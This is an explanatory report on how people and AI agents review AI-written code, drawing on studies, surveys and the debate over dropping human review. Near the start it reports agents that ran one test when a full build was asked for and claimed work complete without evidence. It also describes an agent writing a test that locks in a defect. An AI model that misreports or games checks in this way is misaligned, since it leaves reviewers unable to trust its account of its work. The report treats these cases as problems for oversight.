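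Researchers are starting to test memory across sessions directly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes two such tests. MemoryCode tests whether an agent can act on instructions from earlier sessions amid irrelevant material, and SWE-Bench-CL gives agents a repository's issues in chronological order. These tests could show whether an agent retains what it learned in earlier sessions, but not whether that makes its later code easier to review.

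A session log records the agent's actions and the instructions it received, so a reviewer can check the agent's account of its work against what it did. *AgentLens* (2026) reports on 32 reviews of agent sessions, ten of which found mistakes in how the agent ran or checked its work. The mistakes included running a single test when asked for a full build, and reporting that the work was complete without evidence. A reviewer who saw only the diff could easily miss both. A log is less helpful for understanding why the agent chose one approach over another, which the reviewer may still have to infer.

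A decision record is a short note of what a team decided, why, and what it rejected. The discussion in a code review can serve as one. Bacchelli and Bird cite research at Microsoft by Sutherland and Venolia, who found that review conversations consisted mainly of explaining the reasons for a design. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) finds that AI reviewers are still weak at detecting bugs that take knowledge of the project to spot, and suggests giving them a memory built from past review discussions, design documents and earlier incidents.

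Records like these might help human reviewers too, but group B had written discussions of the compiler's design and still missed the point of it. A record also can't cover a case that nobody considered. If no one thought about gift cards when the shop decided to leave out free gifts, the record won't cover gift cards.

Conventions can make some explanations unnecessary. If a project returns `None` only when data is missing and raises an exception for every other failure, a reviewer who sees `return None` knows what it means without asking the author. Such a convention should be more valuable when the author can't answer, though no experiment in this report has tested that inference.

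A test can preserve a decision in a form a computer can check. This one records that customers have to pay for gift cards.

```python
def test_gift_cards_are_not_free():
    prices = {"gift_card_50": 50}
    assert total_price(prices, ["gift_card_50"]) == 50
```

The current version of `total_price` returns 0 here, so the test fails and exposes the defect. The test will do the same in every later session, whichever agent is working, as long as the project runs it and nobody changes it. But if an agent bases the test on the function's current behavior, it may write 0 as the expected result instead of 50. The test would then pass, and a later reviewer could take it as proof that the shop meant to give gift cards away.

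## Do reviewers read neat AI-written code closely enough?

Nobody has measured whether reviewers use the effort that neat code saves them to look for more defects. In the closest experiment, reviewers spent longer on code they believed an AI had written, but they didn't seem to read it in more detail. Neatness is some evidence that a human author was careful, but it may be no evidence of correctness when a model writes neatly whether or not its logic is right.

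### How much of this code do people review?

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61% of the agent-written pull requests they examined. Only AI reviewers handled another 23%, which leaves 16% with any visible contribution from a person. But a maintainer can inspect a change and approve it without leaving a comment, and Duma and colleagues counted these silent approvals as no review because they couldn't tell the two apart. People may therefore have looked at many more than 16% of these changes.

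The 61% also depends on which projects are in the sample. In repositories with pull requests from both people and agents, only 29% of the agent-written ones had no recorded review.

| In the same repositories | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Had some recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Only people took part | 6% | 17% |
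| Comments by people on the change itself, per 100 pull requests | 43 | 74 |

People took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent wrote the code, but they wrote fewer comments on agents' changes. The last row excludes commands to AI agents and other software, which made up about a third of people's comments on agent-written pull requests. It still includes remarks as brief as "LGTM" (looks good to me), and Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size of the changes. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people read agents' code less carefully.

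*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests got less review and discussion than human-written ones and were merged several times faster. It also warns that such trends are unstable.

Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds of discussion when people reviewed AI-written code, which seems to contradict this. But they counted comments within conversations that a reviewer had already started about particular lines. Reviewers may start fewer conversations about AI-written code and still have longer ones. The increase is also small, from an average of 1.76 comments per conversation to about 1.97.

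Some of the extra discussion had little to do with faults. In one conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed to create one, then said it couldn't, and the exchange ran to 16 turns. Requests for clarification made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on human-written code.

Developers describe more human review than these records show. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Silent approvals may explain part of the difference, and companies may review more than open-source projects do. But 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and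 another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Such a reviewer could easily approve a discount rule that excludes the wrong customers.

### Does an AI label make people read more closely?

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. The 32 participants worked at 20 software organisations and had an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

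The researchers used only human-written code, taken from versions published before ChatGPT existed. In two of each participant's four files, they labeled one or two passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI, with a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Each of the seven passages, which were 2 to 25 lines long, had the label for some participants but not for others. Any difference in how people read a passage should therefore come from the label rather than the code.

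Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. They spent an extra 5 seconds on a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds on average, an increase of a third. On a 25-line passage they spent an extra 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The label made no meaningful difference for very short passages.

Khojah and colleagues estimated how thoroughly participants read by measuring how far their eyes jumped between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading. For most passages, the label changed the average jump of about 100 pixels by only two or three pixels. Even so, many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

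The length of an eye jump is an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because someone who reads a passage twice may notice more without making longer jumps. Reading twice does take longer, and Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research that found a correlation between time spent looking at faulty code and the number of bugs found. But the extra time here was short. Based on Baum and colleagues' regression, a reviewer would find about 0.017 more defects with an extra 15 seconds, or one more for every 60 passages like the longest one.

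The experiment can't show whether the label led people to find more defects, because the researchers planted faults in all four files but did not count how many of those faults participants found. They also told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and people may be less careful when nothing depends on the result.

A passage's complexity mattered more than its length. Khojah and colleagues contrast the six-line passage, which had nested conditions, with a simpler five-line function that followed the same pattern as the functions above it. That function was called `celsius_to_kelvin`, but its description said it converted to Fahrenheit. If reviewers pass quickly over code that matches its surroundings, as Jbara and Feitelson's participants did with repeated blocks, they aren't using the time they save to look for faults in that code, though they could still use it elsewhere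 in the file.

Twenty of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 changed what they looked for, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it less focused on whether the logic was right, while those who trusted it more expected fewer logical errors and so checked readability, coding conventions and consistency with the rest of the code. This could undermine the case for conventions, because a trusting reviewer may spend the extra time checking things that a formatter and a linter have already checked.

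Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label. Seven read it as documentation to help them understand the code, five checked the code against it as a requirement, and two did both. Checking the code against the prompt can reveal a functional defect that looks deliberate in the code, and one participant pointed out a mismatch between the prompt and the code.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, came closer to measuring detection. Their 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers labelled the revision as suggested by either a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. Judging one suggestion is easier than searching a whole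 change for faults, but accepting a wrong suggestion is the same kind of failure as missing a fault.

The result for complexity gives some indirect support to conventions that make code simpler, but not to layout rules, because a formatter can't remove nested conditions.

Labels have had more effect in some other experiments. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Tang and colleagues told some of 28 participants that a language model had written the code they were checking and repairing. Those participants checked some things more and performed better in some respects. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept pull requests labelled as machine-written. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were so different. Tang and colleagues' participants had to make the code work,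 while Singh and colleagues' participants only had to accept or reject a revision.

Reviewers may not know when to change their approach if AI-written code isn't labelled. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that participants in the 28-person study did not reliably recognise machine-generated code unaided.

### When neat code stops being evidence

Reviewers can't give every change the same attention, and they might use neatness as one cue to decide which changes need more. Suppose careful programmers write half of a project's changes and careless programmers write the other half. The careful programmers write neatly 80% of the time and the careless ones 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities from new evidence, the probability that a careful programmer wrote a given neat change is about 73%.

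```text
odds = (0.50 / 0.50) × (0.80 / 0.30) ≈ 2.7
```

Odds of 2.7 to 1 are a probability of 73%, so seeing neat code raises the chance that the author is careful from 50% to 73%. Suppose that 10% of careful programmers' changes and 40% of careless programmers' changes contain a functional defect, and that each programmer's defects are equally common in their neat and untidy changes. Then 25% of all changes are defective, but a neat change is less likely to be defective than an untidy one.

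Suppose a model replaces these programmers, and 25% of its changes are defective too. It writes neatly 95% of the time, whether the change is right or wrong. The second fraction in the formula becomes 0.95 / 0.95, which is 1, so seeing neat code doesn't change the odds of a defect.

| What the reviewer sees | Chance of a defect, human authors | Chance of a defect, model |
|---|---|---|
| Neat code | 18% | 25% |
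| Untidy code | 33% | 25% |

A reviewer who had learned to trust neat code from people would expect 18 of 100 neat changes from the model to be defective, but 25 are. The model is no worse than the programmers on average. The reviewer errs by checking the model's neat changes as lightly as was justified for neat changes from people.

Untidy code could still be informative if a model tends to write it when something has gone wrong. Suppose 25% of a model's changes were defective, and it wrote neatly in 99% of its correct changes and 90% of its defective ones. A neat change would then have a 23% chance of a defect, only slightly below the overall rate, but an untidy one would have a 77% chance. No study has measured these shares for real agents. One of Khojah and colleagues' participants reasoned in a similar way. He would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complicated code,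 but he would be suspicious of the same complexity in AI-written code.

Formatters had already weakened neat layout as evidence of care before agents arrived, because they make a careless programmer's layout look as good as a careful one's. Names, idioms and structure remained better evidence because they took more skill to get right, but models can now write those fluently too. Compliance with an unusual project rule may be more informative, since the agents Dang and colleagues tested often broke rules that appeared only in the documentation. But compliance would mainly suggest that the agent had read the rule, and an agent that has read the rule can still write incorrect logic.

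There is some evidence that people use cues such as readability when they judge code. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Alarcon and colleagues which suggest that readability and the author's reputation affect how people judge whether code is trustworthy. Alarcon and colleagues explained the results with a theory that people sometimes judge a message by working through its content and sometimes by quick cues. *An Eye for Trust* also describes an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, which found that participants preferred human-written patches and linked this preference to the patches' readability and coding style.

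In their own experiment, Yabesi and colleagues tested the effect of reputation by asking 37 students to review six Java patches, each labelled as the work of either a senior developer who charged $100 an hour or a less experienced one who charged $40. The label changed where the students looked but made no significant difference to how well they did. However, the paper describes the students' tasks in two conflicting ways, so its results deserve little weight.

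These experiments are evidence that appearance affects trust, but not that it makes reviewers miss defects. A reviewer may trust a neat change more and still check it properly.

### What reviewers say they require

Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 reviewers matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, apparently in the survey they also used for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* If respondents review code the way they described, neat AI-written code shouldn't get an easy approval.

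| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 53% | 16% |
| Usually approve after reasoning through the critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19% | 44% |

For difficult logic, 53% of respondents said they sometimes relied on a human author's reasoning. Only 15% said they would trust an AI's output because its tests passed. When an AI had written the code, respondents also ranked running it higher among the activities that take up their time.

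Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written pull requests are harder to approve, 29% described code that looked clean or convincing but contained hidden mistakes, and 41% mentioned code that didn't fit the project's context or business rules. The gift card defect in `total_price` fits both descriptions, because the function is easy to read but does the wrong thing for this particular shop.

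Reviewers may not do what they report doing. The survey asked about both kinds of pull request together, which invites people to describe a contrast, and "reasoning through the critical cases" sounds better than "glancing at the tests". In the study by Khojah and colleagues, participants described more thorough reading, but their eye movements showed no sign of it. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues compared people with agents, 70% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded comment from a person. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully without commenting, but probably not most of them.

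Checking critical cases works only if the reviewer thinks of the right ones. A reviewer could carefully check `total_price` with an empty basket, a missing price and a free gift, then approve it without thinking of gift cards.

### Believing that you understand

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that people reviewing AI-written code can think they understand it when they don't. Spinellis explains that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code without AI usually has to understand the code first, or the change won't work. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that has passed its tests has no such check, so they can approve it when they only think they understand it.

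Reviewers have always been able to approve a colleague's code without understanding it, but the colleague normally had to understand something about it to make it work. If an agent writes the change and the submitter only skims it, the reviewer may be the first person who needs to understand it, and nothing in the process confirms that they do.

Spinellis draws on research into the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism much better than they do. In the original study, students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Spinellis suggests the same could happen with algorithms and software designs. He lists the feeling that a change is easy as one of the signals people use to judge their own understanding, so tidy code might strengthen the illusion. For example, someone who reads `total_price` easily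 may feel that they have checked it.

He adds that models make this harder because they generate probable code, so their mistakes tend to look plausible, whereas a person's slip often looks odd to someone who thinks differently. He also describes automation bias, in which people accept automated systems' wrong recommendations and miss problems the systems don't flag.

This is a reasonable explanation of how a careful reviewer could miss a defect in neat code, but most of its evidence comes from outside programming. Singh and colleagues found no reliable sign that people accepted more wrong revisions when the revisions were labeled as AI. That fits poorly with a simple version of automation bias, although plausible code could still mislead reviewers who don't know or care who wrote it.

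Spinellis advises reviewers to be more vigilant, but that may not be enough, because reviewers who wrongly think they understand the code won't know when to look again. Khojah and colleagues found that companies often ask for extra care in their policies without saying what it involves, and recommend giving reviewers a defined procedure instead.

One such procedure would be to predict what the code does before running it. A reviewer who expected `total_price` to charge for a gift card, then saw it return 0, would discover both the defect and their own misreading. This exposes a mistaken belief about any case the reviewer tries but, like checking critical cases, it depends on which baskets the reviewer chooses to test.

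### Should people have to review this code at all?

Monperrus accepts much of the case against relying on human reviewers and concludes that most changes shouldn't need human review. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost than developers, who spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it at large organisations. Agents can also read the whole project and its history rather than just the diff, and they don't get tired.

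He calls the common arrangement, in which agents write the code and a person must approve it, a dead end for two reasons. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so the queue grows and reviewers hurry. Reviewers also end up approving code because it looks right and passes its tests, since reading it closely would take too much effort. If he is right, neat code makes human review less useful by making approval feel safe.

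Monperrus supports the claim about easy approval by citing a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues on code review at Microsoft, from long before coding agents. The GitHub records fit his description but can't confirm it, because of the silent approvals. METR's study is evidence against the strongest form of the claim, because maintainers found functional defects in AI-written patches that had passed the tests. However, they had agreed to take part in a study, and a busy team may not review the same way.

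Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change, and people would step in when the agent reports uncertainty or the change exceeds a set risk threshold. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and code that a named person must legally answer for. He also makes an exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen.

That last exception is harder to apply than it sounds, because someone has to know which changes it covers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small sets of planted bugs and found that they caught from 0% to 100% of them, depending on how well a reader could infer the broken rule from the code. One bug applied a flat tax rate where the rules called for brackets, which a reader could see from the arithmetic. Others broke industry-specific conventions, such as an insurance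 calculation that always divided by 365 instead of the actual number of days.

Free gift cards are a defect of that kind. An AI reviewer without the shop's rules has no reason to flag `total_price` as uncertain, so it wouldn't refer the change to a person. A human reviewer who knows the shop might catch the defect, but one from another team probably wouldn't. The human advantage here comes from knowing the business, and a good specification could give an agent the same information.

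Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may silently approve a defect unlike those it met in training. His main remedy is to require agreement among several independent agents, possibly based on different models. For security, he proposes specialised reviewers, because a model may overlook the kinds of weakness it tends to write. Using several agents should help when the models have different weaknesses, but it helps less when they all lack the same fact. *The Specification as Quality Gate* used models from different developers and found that detection still depended on whether the rule was visible in the code. Many companies don't use independent reviewers. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

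AI reviewers also create work for people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at telling which of its findings are real. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, developers adopted 17% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 57% of those from human reviewers. An unadopted suggestion isn't always a false positive, since developers may fix the problem another way. On c-CRAB, a benchmark from the National University of Singapore, review agents together handled about 40% of real review tasks, according to Daniel Vaughan's blog on Codex. Newer models will probably do better, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents will miss a year from now.

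In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, the most direct reply to Monperrus, Crosley agrees with him that agents have replaced the person who reads a diff line by line for defects, but maintains that review is still necessary. Crosley accepts losing that reader as long as something still establishes that the change should go ahead.

Other programmers reached different conclusions from the same facts. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that review is more valuable now because deciding whether to trust code has become the hard part of software engineering. He adds that a developer working alone on a product with no users has different needs from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. Beck, in *party of one for code review*, agrees with Monperrus that AI produces code faster than any person can review it. He also recalls that before AI did this, he got quick approvals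 for his own pull requests and wondered whether anyone had really looked at them.

Much of this disagreement depends on how many defects a person would catch after agents have reviewed a change. Suppose a set of code changes has 100 defects and the agents catch 80. A human reviewer who caught half of the remaining 20 would keep ten more from reaching users, which could easily be worth the time. But the defects that agents miss may also be hard for people to find, and a reviewer who knows that an agent has already approved the change may look less carefully. If the person caught only one of the 20, Monperrus's argument about cost would be much stronger. None of these studies measured how many of the defects missed by agents a human reviewer catches.

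Teams can still choose where to focus human review. In the survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Harjot Gill, chief executive of the AI review vendor that sponsored the survey, told Kerner that he would sort changes by how they could fail and how much damage they could do, regardless of who wrote them. An engineer who owns the area would review changes to payments, permissions or databases. Gill has a commercial interest in the answer, but his rule has the advantage of not depending on how tidy the code looks or how confident an agent is. Under this rule, someone who knows what the shop sells would review `total_price`, because the function determines what customers pay.
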